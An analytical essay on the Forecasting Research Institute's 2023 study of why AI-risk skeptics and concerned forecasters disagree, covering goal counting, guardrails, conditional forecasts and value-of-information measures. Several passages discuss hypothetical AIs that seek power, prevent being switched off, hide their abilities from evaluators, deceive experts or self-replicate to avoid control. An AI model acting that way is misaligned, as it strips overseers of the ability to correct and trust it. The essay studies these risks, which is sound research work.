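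Rosenberg and colleagues think that differing views on the likelihood of dangerous goals explain a significant amount of the disagreement. They describe the dispute as being over whether "goals that incentivise killing everyone" are rare or common. That is a different question from whether good values are rare. Suppose 5% of the values an AI might acquire are good for people, 10% give it a reason to kill everyone and the remaining 85% do neither. Then Riley is right that good values are rare, and a skeptic is also right that goals that give an AI a reason to kill everyone are rare. They would disagree about extinction only if Riley thought that most of the 85% also gave an AI a reason to kill everyone. The usual argument for that view is instrumental convergence.

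### Even odds and countless goals

Claire, a skeptic, wrote that an AI was just as likely to become benevolent as malevolent. Taken literally, this is alarming and cannot explain a very low forecast. FRI's figures for the difference between Riley and Claire imply that Claire's forecast was 0.0000001%, or one in a billion. If Claire really gave a superintelligent machine a 50% chance of being malevolent, other beliefs must have lowered the forecast by a factor of 500 million. More likely, Claire meant only that nobody had shown malevolence to be more probable than benevolence.

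Claire's comparison leaves out AIs that are neither benevolent nor malevolent. An AI could aim to prove theorems or make steel and be indifferent to people. Concerned participants especially worried about this case. Xander repeated Yudkowsky's line that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but can use your atoms for something else. If indifferent goals are far more numerous than kind or cruel ones, knowing that kindness and cruelty are equally likely does little to help estimate the overall danger.

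In another discussion, Claire countered this point by saying that people are mostly indifferent to ants and mostly leave them alone. Pascal, a concerned participant, had asked whether it would matter if an AI could exterminate humanity with less than 0.1% of its resources. Claire conceded that people might wipe out the ants if it took so little, and Flint, another skeptic, said that this would be persuasive to them too. So these two skeptics expected extermination to take a lot of resources, and an indifferent AI to have better uses for them. They didn't regard indifference as safe in itself.

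Gus, also a skeptic, did include indifference. An AI's attitude to people could be anything from benevolence to hatred, Gus wrote, and there was no reason to assume the motives that lead to extinction. Gus put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek extinction at 15%, and suspected that a few other skeptics would find even that too high. But Gus's forecast of existential catastrophe was only 0.5%. Dividing one by the other, which the study doesn't do, gives about 3.3% for everything else that would have to go wrong. If Gus became certain that such an AI would seek extinction and changed no other belief, the forecast would rise to only about 3.3%, still far below the concerned median. (The calculation assumes that Gus's whole 0.5% came from AIs that seek extinction. If some of it came from misuse or accidents, the rise would be smaller.)

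Blake made a more general version of the argument, saying that the future of AI could go in a nearly infinite number of ways and that the concerned participants found the terrible ones easier to imagine than the benign ones. Wesley also argued from the range of possible futures or goals, but concluded that very few of them left humans alive.

This kind of counting is flawed because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities, even when the facts about AI stay the same. With two equally likely categories, benevolent and malevolent, benevolence has a 50% chance. Adding an equally likely category for indifference lowers that to a third. Splitting indifference into a thousand particular goals, such as making steel or proving theorems, and giving each an equal share lowers it to about 0.1%.

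Good values could be a tiny share of all possible values and still be what training usually produces, because developers don't pick an AI's goals at random. Nearly all possible computer programs are useless at translating French, for example, but training reliably produces programs that do it well. This weakens both Riley's argument from a narrow target and the skeptics' argument that murderous goals are a small part of a very large set. Both arguments need a further claim about which goals training tends to produce.

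The concerned side's best reply is that training selects for good behaviour, and more than one set of goals can lead to the same behaviour. Stella compared this to a person who predicts what an animal will do without thinking like the animal. An AI trained on human data might likewise imitate people without sharing their goals, and then go wrong in an unfamiliar situation, like the AI that tampers with its cameras. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. This reply counts only the goals that fit the training, which is much better than counting all possible goals. But the outcome still depends on which of those goals training tends to find, and neither side had a way to measure that.

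### A motive for extinction

Ike objected that there is no convincing argument for being highly certain that an AI would consider it worthwhile to eliminate or subjugate nearly all humans. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats extinction as nearly inevitable, but it does much less to refute the median concerned participant, whose forecast of 20% is far from certainty. A forecast near zero would need a positive reason to think that AI won't want to do this or won't be able to.

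An AI could also cause human extinction without considering it worthwhile, as Ike accepted in a forum discussion. Ike wrote that an AI that didn't care whether humans lived or died might develop a chemical or biological tool that happened to kill them, just as people have unintentionally driven many species extinct.

Ike's stronger point in that discussion was that an AI powerful enough to kill more than 60% of humanity would have little to fear from the survivors, and so little reason to spend energy hunting them down. Kim, another skeptic, extended this by arguing that the AIs most capable of exterminating people would be the least likely to try, because they would have the least need to. Less powerful AIs would have more reason to try but would be more likely to fail.

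Kim's argument works best against an AI that kills people because they threaten it. In Xander's scenario, the AI wants resources. Early in its expansion it would be short of them, and the Earth's would be the easiest to get, so it would lose out by leaving people in control of them. Riley added that large infrastructure projects could cause extinction as a side effect. Kim might answer that an AI this capable could get materials elsewhere, but it might not bother to spare the Earth if it didn't care about anyone living there. The disagreement then depends on how likely training is to produce even a slight concern for people.

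### Human data and good guardrails

Dean thought there was a high probability that a superintelligent AI would be neutral or favourable to humans, because of how people would develop it and because of its "inherent qualities". Dean gave no separate probabilities for these two outcomes, which the concerned participants would treat separately. A favourable AI would mean that developers had succeeded in giving it good values, and that these were easier to specify than Riley believed. If the AI is neutral, they may have failed, and Dean's optimism depends on that failure being harmless.

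Dean expected general intelligence to emerge from models that learn from human writing and absorb human goals and values in the process. An anonymous skeptic took the same view, while agreeing with the concerned group that a vastly superintelligent AI would "of course" take power. This skeptic thought such an AI would descend from earlier AIs that had developed within human values, so its values would be at least somewhat favourable to people. The skeptic thus directly denied that good values are hard to specify.

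Stella's point about imitation is the obvious objection to this. Dean argued that a system below superintelligence would be bad enough at deception for people to notice, and that a deceptive system would probably perform worse than an honest one because deception uses resources and complicates behaviour. This is a reasonable argument about AIs that deliberately hide their goals, but it doesn't cover a system that learned the wrong goal and isn't hiding it.

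Some skeptics thought that great intelligence would lead to better goals. Blake called the opposite view "the fallacy of dumb superintelligence". On the skeptics' view, a mind that understood the world very well would have better things to do than rampage through the universe collecting resources. It might explore, create beauty, or just do mathematics forever with a few solar panels. One of FRI's moderators replied that nearly all of these purposes would benefit from more energy and freedom from interference. The moderator also suggested that an AI with wonderful purposes could still kill everyone by accident, for instance by cooling the planet for its data centres, so people would be safe only if it actively wanted to protect them.

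Blake answered that an AI might need very few resources, and that the accident was possible but unlikely. Neither Blake nor the moderator had evidence about what goals very intelligent machines would have. Blake relied on an analogy with the most intelligent humans and animals, which evolved to live in groups and may be a poor guide to anything else. The moderator, who was arguing partly to draw Blake out, admitted being unsure whether such scenarios were likely.

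James objected to AI experts' views on protection rather than values, writing that they underestimate how extensive guardrails will be and "the merit of very good but not perfect guardrails". Someone who accepts Riley's narrow target can still agree with this, since tests, monitoring and restricted access can stop an AI with bad values from doing much damage. Elsewhere James compared society to an immune system, with AIs that search for misaligned AIs and people who respond to every new harm. An immune system doesn't need to stop every infection at once, as long as the body usually recovers.

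James's forecast of the risk was low partly because safety researchers' forecasts were high, since worried people work harder on the problem. A forecaster who reasons this way may think alignment is very hard and still expect success because everyone knows it is hard.

Stella gave the best reply to the argument for guardrails. She argued that someone will eventually build a highly intelligent system with an open-ended goal, and that careful developers' systems won't be able to stop it if they are safe only because their abilities are limited. James could respond that many limited systems, together with governments and armies, might stop it even if one couldn't. They would then disagree about whether anyone would be in a position to learn from the first serious failure. If people could learn from it, near misses would be tolerable, and James's view of slight errors follows naturally from expecting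 that they could.

### Eve and Wesley on paper clips

The two beliefs were mixed together in an argument on a forum thread from April 2023. Its title was the claim that goals that incentivise killing everyone are very rare. On April 5, Eve, a skeptic, posted a long passage by Andrei Plakhov, a technical lead for AI at the Russian company Yandex. Plakhov discusses the familiar story in which a factory owner tells an AI to make as many paper clips as possible, and the AI kills everyone to get more resources and avoid interference.

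Plakhov thinks that no competent engineer would set such a goal. Machine learning relies on regularisation, a family of techniques that reward small or simple solutions. A realistic goal would be to make a lot of paper clips with limited time and resources, and each part of the reward would level off. Making a quadrillion clips in a year would score worse than making a billion in six months. Plakhov accepts that a badly set goal could still lead the machine to steal, evade taxes or even kill workers through neglect, but argues that a limited reward would give it no incentive to end the world.

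Wesley replied on April 21 that worried machine learning researchers mostly didn't believe the paper clip story, and were concerned that an AI wouldn't care what people meant, not that it would fail to understand. Wesley distinguished getting a system to care about the right things from specifying what those things are, and was more worried about the first. Yudkowsky's long list of human values bears mostly on the second. Both are part of specification difficulty in the broad sense, because failing at either leaves the AI with the wrong values.

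Wesley also cited a theorem by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli about agents that seek power, for example by keeping their options open or avoiding shutdown. The theorem includes agents with limited goals, such as ones that settle for a good enough result. Wesley doubted that stealing and world domination were as different as Plakhov believed. In Wesley's view, the same ordinary reasoning in a powerful enough system could leave people with very little control, as happened to other human species when *Homo sapiens* arrived.

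Later that day, Eve accused Wesley of pattern-matching instead of engaging with the argument. Eve agreed that AI systems often find destructive shortcuts, citing game-playing bots that refuse to move because of how their developers scored them. But Eve argued that a plan that ended the world would violate the limits in any reward that developers could train on. On April 22, Wesley answered that the theorem doesn't require unlimited goals.

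Limiting the goal may not be enough. Suppose an AI scores 1 if it makes a billion paper clips by December and 0 if it doesn't, with nothing added for extra clips. If there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes, it can raise its expected score from 0.99 towards 1 by preventing that. A penalty for using resources could outweigh such a small gain, so Plakhov's proposal might still work. But the penalty would have to cover every drastic action, including ones nobody had thought of. The dispute, which began over how much harm errors would do, has therefore become one about specification. Plakhov thinks that writing such limits is about as hard as defining a paper clip, whereas Stella wrote elsewhere that it is quite hard.

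On April 23, Eve made a different argument, based on how developers train language models. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers then train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. Eve argued that if developers make a mistake in their starting examples and miss it in the ratings, they can still check a random sample of highly rated answers to see whether the model is pursuing the wrong objective. Eve didn't expect the repairs to go on endlessly, because each one would strengthen the model's humanlike attitude. Eve also argued that a model could not keep a hidden plan through training, because it can't control how training changes it.

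This was a better argument than Plakhov's because it gave developers a way to find and correct errors. Its weakness is that it relies on people recognising bad answers, which becomes harder as AI systems do work that people can't easily check. That was one of Wesley's two main worries. Eve also remarked that rewards are only a mechanism for selecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If so, a trained model need not have the reward as its goal, and a limit written into the reward may not limit the model's own goals. Eve's remark therefore undermines the Plakhov passage that started the thread, although neither of them pointed this out.

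Wesley replied on April 24 that the theorem applies to any agent that chooses plans by their expected value, whether or not its rewards level off. This answered Eve's original claim but didn't establish much danger. The theorem describes what happens under most settings of such an agent's goals, so it is another count of possible goals and doesn't show whether training would produce one of the power-seeking settings. Dean objected similarly in the same thread that general AI would have more intricate goals than the theorem's agents. Dean also thought that the other paper Wesley had cited, by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, listed possible problems without making a strong case that they would occur together and cause a catastrophe.

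Eve then took the blame for the heated tone and proposed separating their disagreement about whether the behaviour in the papers was real power-seeking or just poor performance on a badly chosen measure from their disagreement about how much risk would follow from it. Wesley agreed that the size of the risk was worth discussing and suggested looking for a question precise enough to forecast. Neither had given a probability for any of the claims they argued over.

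### Doubting alignment and still forecasting low

In a call, Wesley asked Blake whether existing safeguards worked, or whether people would invent better ones in time. Blake didn't know enough to be definite, but said that the current ones didn't look sufficient and that better ones might not arrive in time, as a concerned participant could have said. Yet Blake put the chance of an existential catastrophe at roughly one in a thousand, and Wesley could not see how that estimate fitted with the other answers.

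Blake's forecast was low for other reasons. Blake argued that people are diverse and hard to kill, that a disaster would have to happen within what Blake called an incredibly short window, and that societies would make decisions about AI along the way. A moderator suggested that Blake left most of the probability for possibilities that nobody had thought of, and Blake agreed that this might be fair. Wesley asked why humans should end up fine in nearly all of those. Blake, a skeptic, doubted that developers would get AI under control and still gave a very low forecast, so adopting Riley's view of alignment might have changed it very little.

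The mismatch may also mean that Blake's number did not come from the stated reasons. The skeptics already had low forecasts when FRI recruited them, and people are good at finding reasons for what they already believe. The same may be true of the concerned participants. Rosenberg and colleagues report that three skeptics in the final survey named the long chain of events needed for extinction as their main disagreement with the concerned group.

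## How forecasts responded to imagined progress on alignment

People can argue hard for a belief that has little effect on their forecasts, so conditional forecasts are a more direct test of its influence. Someone who fears AI mainly because good values are hard to specify should become much less worried when they imagine that researchers have solved alignment. If their forecast doesn't change, either it was based on other reasons or they doubt that the imagined solution would work.

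Rosenberg and colleagues collected hundreds of conditional forecasts in the 2023 study, including a few about progress on alignment. None measured beliefs about how narrow the target for good AI values is or how much harm slight errors would do, so any conclusion about those two beliefs is still an inference.

### How the questions worked

FRI's staff and the participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The staff turned the most promising into 37 yes-or-no questions, all but one about events by 2030. Participants made "flash" forecasts on 33 of these, spending about ten minutes on each, and spent about an hour on each of the other four.

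For each question, a participant gave three probabilities:

- *u*, the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100
- *c*, the chance that the answer to the crux turns out to be yes
- *y*, the chance of existential catastrophe if the answer is yes

FRI did not ask for *n*, the chance of existential catastrophe if the answer is no, because the other three numbers determine it. A consistent person's current forecast is the average of *y* and *n*, weighted by how likely each answer is, so:

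n = (u − c × y) / (1 − c)

On one question, for example, the concerned participant Yael gave 22.9% for *u*, 31.5% for *c* and 30.5% for *y*, which makes *n* about 19.4%.

FRI dropped thirteen of the 647 sets of answers. Six implied a negative probability even after FRI had asked for corrections, and seven implied that catastrophe was either certain or impossible if the answer was no.

When asked for *y*, participants could imagine the event happening with everything else unchanged, or they could also consider what it would reveal about the world. Rosenberg and colleagues think most did the latter. For instance, a solution to alignment by 2030 might suggest that companies had become more careful or that AI had turned out to be easier to understand. The forecasts therefore measure how reassuring the news would be, which may overstate how much the solution itself would reduce the risk.

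### Measuring a crux

FRI ranked the questions with two measures based on the logarithmic score, which gives a forecaster the logarithm of the probability they assigned to whatever happened. If the right probability is *p* and someone forecasts *q* instead, they can expect to lose this much:

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, calculated here with base-10 logarithms. FRI chose a logarithmic measure because it thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a change from 15% to 18%.

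Value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects the answer to a crux to change their own forecast:

VOI = c × D(y, u) + (1 − c) × D(n, u)

Take a concerned forecaster who puts existential catastrophe at 25%, gives a solution to alignment by 2030 a 5% chance, and would drop to 2% if it arrived. If it didn't arrive, the forecast would rise to 26.2%. The formula gives a VOI of about 0.0048. The most this person could learn from any question is about 0.244, the value of being told for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The alignment question therefore offers only about 2% of the possible information, even though a yes would remove more than nine-tenths of this person's worry, because a yes is so unlikely. (FRI didn't publish this example. It uses the group's medians as if they were one person's answers.)

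Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer to a crux should narrow or widen the disagreement between two people. FRI measures the disagreement between forecasts *a* and *b* by adding up what each person would gain by switching to the other's forecast if the other were right:

G(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

VOD is the present disagreement minus the expected disagreement once both people know the answer. With subscripts for the two people:

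VOD = G(u₁, u₂) − [c × G(y₁, y₂) + (1 − c) × G(n₁, n₂)]

The two should end up closer together if the VOD is positive and further apart if it is negative. Since they may disagree about the probability of *c*, FRI combines their probabilities by converting each to odds, taking the square root of the product of the two odds, and converting the result back to a probability.

FRI illustrates this with Yael and the skeptic Blake, on the question that narrowed disagreement the most. The question was whether ARC Evals or a similar group would find, by the end of 2030, that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. ARC Evals, now called METR, tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

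| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of existential catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.33 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The combined chance of a yes is 22.17%. On FRI's measure, the disagreement is about 0.493 now, 0.696 after a yes and 0.401 after a no. The expected disagreement is about 0.466, which is 5.35% less than at present. FRI took 5.35% off the gap of 22.7 points to get an expected gap of 21.48. (A plain weighted average of the two later gaps would be 21.67.)

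Even this small narrowing depends on Yael and Blake disagreeing about how likely a yes is. Yael's two conditional forecasts average to Yael's present forecast when weighted by Yael's own 31.5% probability of a yes. FRI's combined probability is lower, which gives more weight to the reassuring answer and lowers Yael's expected forecast. If Blake had also said 31.5%, the same formula would have shown the disagreement widening very slightly. Blake's forecast hardly moves in either case.

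### The alignment questions

Three of the flash questions were about hypothetical good news on alignment. The table gives each group's median answers, with the evaluation question for comparison. The last column shows VOD for the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, as a percentage of that pair's current disagreement.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of yes: concerned, skeptics | Concerned forecast: if yes, if no | Skeptic forecast: if yes, if no | VOD |
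|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5%, 5% | 2%, 23.82% | 0.10%, 0.10% | −1.95% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.39% | 0.10%, 0.10% | −10.33% |
| A capable language model never describes violence | 10%, 5% | 8%, 23.75% | 0.10%, 0.10% | −1.31% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.78% | 1.00%, 0.10% | +5.35% |

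The solution in the first row counted only if most people who had thought about it carefully agreed that it should work in principle. A panel of experts chosen by the concerned group would decide whether this had happened. Both groups thought such a solution equally unlikely, but they disagreed about how much it would improve humanity's chances of survival. If one were found, the median concerned participant would become far less worried, while the median skeptic's forecast would stay at 0.10%.

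The second question asked whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say that their estimate of the risk had halved. If they did, the concerned group's median forecast would fall to 6%, about a quarter of its starting figure and so a larger drop than the question required of the researchers. But researchers could also lower their estimates because governments had imposed strict rules or AI progress had slowed, so the 6% is weaker evidence about AI values than the 2% forecast for a solution.

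In the more revealing "no violence" question, forecasters imagined a language model that performed well on a wide range of tasks but would never describe violence, whatever anyone typed. Developers would have to show this through both the model's resistance to deliberate attempts to trick it and sound theoretical reasoning. The rule is easy to state, and obeying it requires no grasp of boredom, autonomy or the other values on Yudkowsky's list. Yet the concerned group's median forecast is only 8% if developers succeed.

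Several concerned participants said it was the theoretical reasoning that would reassure them. Ume thought the feat would require a very advanced understanding of how language models work inside, and Wesley considered it nearly as hard as alignment itself. For these participants, much of the difficulty seems to be making a system reliably follow any rule at all. That is specification difficulty in the broad sense, but it doesn't depend on human values being complicated. Someone could hold this view and still think a fairly wide range of AI values would be acceptable, as long as developers could be sure of getting the ones they aimed for.

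FRI also asked two flash questions about instrumental convergence. One was whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples of it in AI models from different fields. The other was whether at least 40% of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists and other experts would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would seek things like survival and resources. Neither question had any VOI for the median person in either group, even though both groups had elsewhere called the hypothesis important. Ume thought such examples would be easy to produce, and Wesley said everything depended on who was judging them.

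### Why good news can count as divisive

A yes to any of the three questions about progress on alignment would bring the two groups' medians much closer together. The negative VOD figures still indicate divergence because VOD is an average over both answers, and everyone expected the answer to be no.

The median pair for the question about the five researchers was Riley, at 30%, and Claire, at one in a billion. Riley gave the event a 20% chance and would lower the 30% forecast to 15% if it happened, which implies a rise to 33.8% if it didn't. Claire gave the event a 1% chance and would keep the same forecast either way. Their combined probability for the event is about 4.8%, so FRI's calculation puts most of the weight on the case where it doesn't happen and Riley becomes more worried. The expected disagreement grows by 10.33%.

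If Claire had also given the event a 20% chance, the same formula would give an increase of only about 0.3%. Nearly all the divergence therefore comes from Claire's greater doubt that the researchers would change their minds. The effect is reversed for the evaluation question, because skeptics thought the alarming answer was less likely. Both groups gave the solution to alignment the same median probability, and the expected change in disagreement is small.

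VOD is useful for choosing which questions to track until 2030. It is a poor measure of how much of today's disagreement is due to alignment, because it gives less weight to events that people consider unlikely. The forecasts that assume a question resolves yes are better for that purpose.

### How much of the gap survives a solution

At the start of the study, the medians were 25% for the concerned group and 0.10% for the skeptics, a gap of 24.9 percentage points. If a solution arrives, the medians are 2% and 0.10%, and the gap is 1.9 points. By this measure, assuming a solution removes about 92% of the disagreement. (The calculations in this part use FRI's medians but are not FRI's own.)

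Much more of the disagreement remains in relative terms. The concerned group's median forecast starts at 250 times the skeptics' and is still 20 times theirs after an imagined solution to alignment. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold difference counts equally, the disagreement shrinks by only about 46%.

| Imagined event | Gap in points | Reduction in points | Ratio | Reduction on a log scale |
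|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | | 250 | |
| Solution to alignment | 1.9 | 92% | 20 | 46% |
| Researchers halve their estimates | 5.9 | 76% | 60 | 26% |
| No-violence language model | 7.9 | 68% | 80 | 21% |

The two scales give different results because the skeptics' forecast is so close to zero. That makes the gap in points almost equal to the concerned group's forecast, so anything that makes that group much less worried will seem to explain nearly all of the gap. Suppose the concerned group instead became convinced that an AI that would otherwise have killed everyone would fail 92% of the time. Their median would again fall from 25% to 2%, and the gap in points would again shrink by 92%. Each of the two beliefs would then seem to account for 92% of the same disagreement.

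On the log scale, each of the two beliefs accounts for 46% of the disagreement. These shares can be added, so changing both beliefs would remove 92% of the disagreement and take the concerned forecast to 0.16%, close to the skeptics' 0.10%. As with the chain of steps, the factor by which a belief changes the forecast is the better measure of how much that belief matters. Percentage points are more useful for deciding how much to spend on prevention, since a fall from 25% to 2% reduces expected harm far more than a fall from 2% to 0.16%.

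FRI's own measure, G, gives a third result. It equals the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log odds, so it falls sharply when both gaps shrink. When the forecasts change from 25% and 0.10% to 2% and 0.10%, G falls by about 96%. Using G to estimate how much of the disagreement comes from alignment would therefore give an even higher figure than using percentage points, and would have the same problem of double counting.

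The log scale also has a weakness: small differences between very low probabilities can change the result a lot. If the skeptics' median had been 0.5% instead of 0.10%, the same fall in the concerned forecast would have removed about 65% of the disagreement. Few people can tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.5% risk by thinking about it. One skeptic changed a forecast by a factor of ten and admitted that there was very little logic behind the change. These forecasts are therefore too imprecise to support an estimate more exact than roughly half of the disagreement.

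The effect could be larger in the XPT. If the tournament's AI experts also divided their forecasts by 12.5 on learning that alignment had been solved, their 3% forecast for extinction by 2100 would fall to 0.24%, below the superforecasters' 0.38%. Doubts about alignment could then account for the whole gap. But nobody asked the XPT's experts how a solution would change their forecasts, and their reasons may differ from the concerned group's.

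### Why the skeptics hardly moved

The skeptics' forecasts had room to fall, and they went lower when an event seemed relevant. Their median is 0.05% if corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level, and 0.09% if countries enforce a six-month pause in AI research.

The skeptics' existing confidence that alignment would go well is not enough to explain a forecast that stays the same. If a skeptic's 0.10% forecast comes entirely from the small chance that developers fail to align a powerful AI, a reliable solution would remove most of that chance, and the forecast should fall towards zero however confident the skeptic was before. When the forecast doesn't change, either it comes from risks that a solution would leave in place, such as a person using an obedient AI as a weapon, or the skeptic doesn't believe the solution is real.

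The skeptics quite likely doubted the imagined solution. It only had to be theoretical, and many of them gave little weight to theory without a demonstration. The panel that would approve it was also made up of experts chosen by the other side. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that answers may mostly reflect how closely participants expected the panel's opinion to match the real danger. Trust clearly mattered on the question about the five researchers, where seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not have changed their forecasts at all. Gus explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, and that the effect would depend on why they had changed their minds.

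A solution would also have moved the skeptics more than the medians suggest. Their median VOI for the question is 0.00000039, tiny but above zero, so at least half of those who answered would have changed their forecasts a little. For someone at 0.10% who gives the solution a 5% chance, that VOI means a fall to about 0.08%. If most of the changes were about that size, many skeptics would have changed their forecasts slightly and very few would have changed them a lot.

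### How far to trust the numbers

All three questions about good news were flash forecasts, and FRI has some evidence that ten minutes was too short. It asked one question, about whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030, in both a flash and an hour-long version. The concerned group's median forecast of existential catastrophe if the disasters happen was 37% in the flash version and 17% in the hour-long version, which is below the group's starting point. With more thought, the group treated the disasters as mildly reassuring instead of alarming, perhaps because participants had time to consider how governments would respond.

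The evaluation question also had a flash version with slightly different wording. The concerned group's median chance of a yes was 40% in the flash version and 25% in the longer one. Nobody knows whether another fifty minutes would have changed the 2% for an alignment solution by a similar amount. A fair amount of error would still leave a fall from 25% to 2% largely intact, but it might change the exact percentage of the gap that the fall removes.

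With eleven people in each group, a few unusual answers can also change the median. FRI tested its rankings by repeatedly drawing new groups of eleven from the participants, so that some people appeared more than once in a group and others not at all.

The question about the five researchers ranked near the top of the concerned group's list in almost every draw. For the skeptics, the order of most questions was largely due to chance.

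The medians in one row can come from different people. For the alignment solution, the concerned group's conditional medians are 2% and 23.82%, both below the 25% it started from. No single person could consistently give all three answers, because a person's starting probability must lie between their two conditional ones. On the question about the researchers, a person who started at 25%, gave the event a 20% chance and would fall to 6% if it happened should rise to 29.75% if it didn't. The group's median was higher, at 32.39%. The table therefore shows where each group's answers were centred, not how a typical member reasoned.

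People may also misjudge how much an event would change their forecasts. Concerned participants often expected particular AI policies to change theirs very little. Yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. If they underestimated the effect of policy, they may also have overestimated or underestimated the effect of an alignment solution.

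Even if the 2% figure is perfectly accurate, it is weak evidence about how narrow the concerned group thinks the target is. A concerned participant could lower their forecast to 2% while still believing that very few AI values are good for people, because they trust the solution to let developers hit one of them. The solution might also avoid the problem, for example by making an AI that accepts correction and so never needs a complete set of good values. The forecast shows that the group's worry depends heavily on alignment being unsolved, but not whether they think alignment is hard because the target is narrow, because training is unreliable, or because slight errors are so harmful that an AI's values must be nearly perfect.

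### The missing question about failure

None of the 37 questions asked participants to assume that alignment fails. The closest is a "no" answer to the solution question, but that only means that no accepted theory exists by 2030. Both groups thought this was 95% likely, so their forecasts assuming it are close to their unconditional forecasts.

If we assume for simplicity that all the danger comes from misaligned AI, two skeptics could both forecast a 0.10% chance of existential catastrophe for different reasons. One might be 99% sure that developers will succeed at alignment but think failure would lead to catastrophe 10% of the time. The other might expect failure half the time but think it would lead to catastrophe only 0.2% of the time. If told that alignment will succeed, both should lower their forecasts to about zero, so their answers to FRI's question wouldn't reveal this difference.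 If told that it will fail, the first should go up to 10% and the second to 0.2%.

A concerned forecaster who starts at 25% and puts the chance that alignment fails at 90% would go to about 28% if told that it will fail. The first skeptic would then be within a factor of three of the concerned forecaster, so most of their disagreement would have come from different views of how hard alignment is. The second skeptic would still be lower by a factor of about 140, so almost none of the disagreement would have come from that. FRI's published medians are compatible with a skeptic group made up mostly of either kind.

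Some of the other questions give a little indirect evidence, because they imagined AI systems behaving badly. One was whether a leading model would show that it could deceive human experts over a sustained period. The skeptics' median forecast is 0.22% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't. Another was whether developers would try to disable an expensive AI system after it had sought power, for example by taking over a bank account or manipulating people. The skeptics' median is 0.20% if they did and 0.12% if they didn't. Such discoveries would roughly double the skeptics' forecasts but leave them far below the concerned group's. A question that assumed outright failure might have had a much larger effect on forecasts, since a deceptive model in 2030 would not prove that the far more powerful systems of later decades would have bad values.

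The evaluation question produced the largest increases in individual skeptics' forecasts. If evaluators found the three abilities, Gus's forecast would rise from 0.5% to 5% and Kim's from 0.02% to 5%. Both explained the change mainly by the difficulty of control. Gus wrote that such systems would be hard to control and increasingly independent, but "need not be misaligned". Kim feared that even if most advanced AIs were aligned, a single mistake or one "grumpy human" could release an AI that spread like a virus and that nobody could track down.

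Ume, one of the concerned participants, took the same finding as evidence that developers had got the values right. Ume argued that a dangerous system clever enough to pass the tests would probably hide its abilities, so one that displayed them openly was more likely to be aligned. The finding would lower Ume's forecast from 60% to 3%, although it would make two skeptics much more worried about losing control.

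## Estimates for each step from powerful AI to extinction

None of the conditional questions in the 2023 study separated an AI that decides to kill everyone from a person who uses an AI to do it. A survey of long-term outcomes in the same study did. One of the participants suggested the survey, and FRI asked both groups how likely each of eleven futures was by 2100, assuming that nothing other than AI had caused extinction. FRI worded the futures so that no two of them could both happen. Rosenberg and colleagues report these medians:

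| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| People use powerful AI to cause extinction on purpose | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction on purpose | 12% | 0.02% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction that neither people nor AI intend | 3% | 0.01% |
| AI or its users cut the population to less than half its 2023 level, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because people use AI to do harm | 2% | 4% |
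| Very low well-being, mainly because of AI without human direction | 1% | 2.5% |
| Middling well-being | 10% | 25.5% |
| High well-being | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI exists but is not in wide use | 4% | 20.4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 12% | 10% |
| Something else | 4% | 1% |

Well-being here means the average score, from 0 to 10, that people in the median country give their own lives. A score below 4 counts as very low, and a score above 8 counts as high. For 2020 to 2022, the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

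Medians for separate outcomes need not add up to the median for all of them together. The concerned group's figures for the six bad outcomes at the top of the table total 23.5%, but when FRI asked for the chance that any one of the six would happen by 2100, the group's median was 35%. The skeptics' figures total almost exactly the 7.6% they gave for the whole set. (The sums, ratios and shares in this section are calculated from published figures unless the text says otherwise, and they are only rough guides.)

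The concerned group was much more worried about extinction than the skeptics, but it was also far more hopeful that AI would make life excellent. It gave high well-being a 38% chance, nearly three times the skeptics' figure. Such a future seems to require AI systems that either have roughly acceptable values or stay under human control, so the typical concerned participant can't have thought both were nearly impossible.

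### What the groups meant by powerful AI

The two groups gave similar probabilities, 88% and 90%, that powerful AI would be developed by 2100. FRI would count it as developed once more than 60% of a panel of US economists agreed that AI had met the definition.

They agreed much less about what such AI would do. In one of the hour-long questions, FRI asked whether world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in any year by 2070. The concerned median was 43% and the skeptic median 2%. The lowest concerned forecast, 15%, was above the highest skeptic forecast, 11.2%. The earlier deadline, 2070 rather than 2100, explains some of the difference from the figures for powerful AI, but the skeptics evidently expected the technology to be less dramatic or to arrive much later.

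Participants in both groups also disagreed about whether such growth would be a bad sign. Ten said it would raise their forecast of existential catastrophe, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Vincent, a concerned participant, would forecast 60% if the growth came and 13.9% if it didn't, because economically useful AI and extremely dangerous AI probably have a lot in common. Stella, also concerned, would go from 10% to 1% if it came and to 19.8% if it didn't. FRI's question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so Stella took a yes to mean that people had learned to control very capable systems. The drop to 1% is another sign that some concerned participants' forecasts depended heavily on doubts about control.

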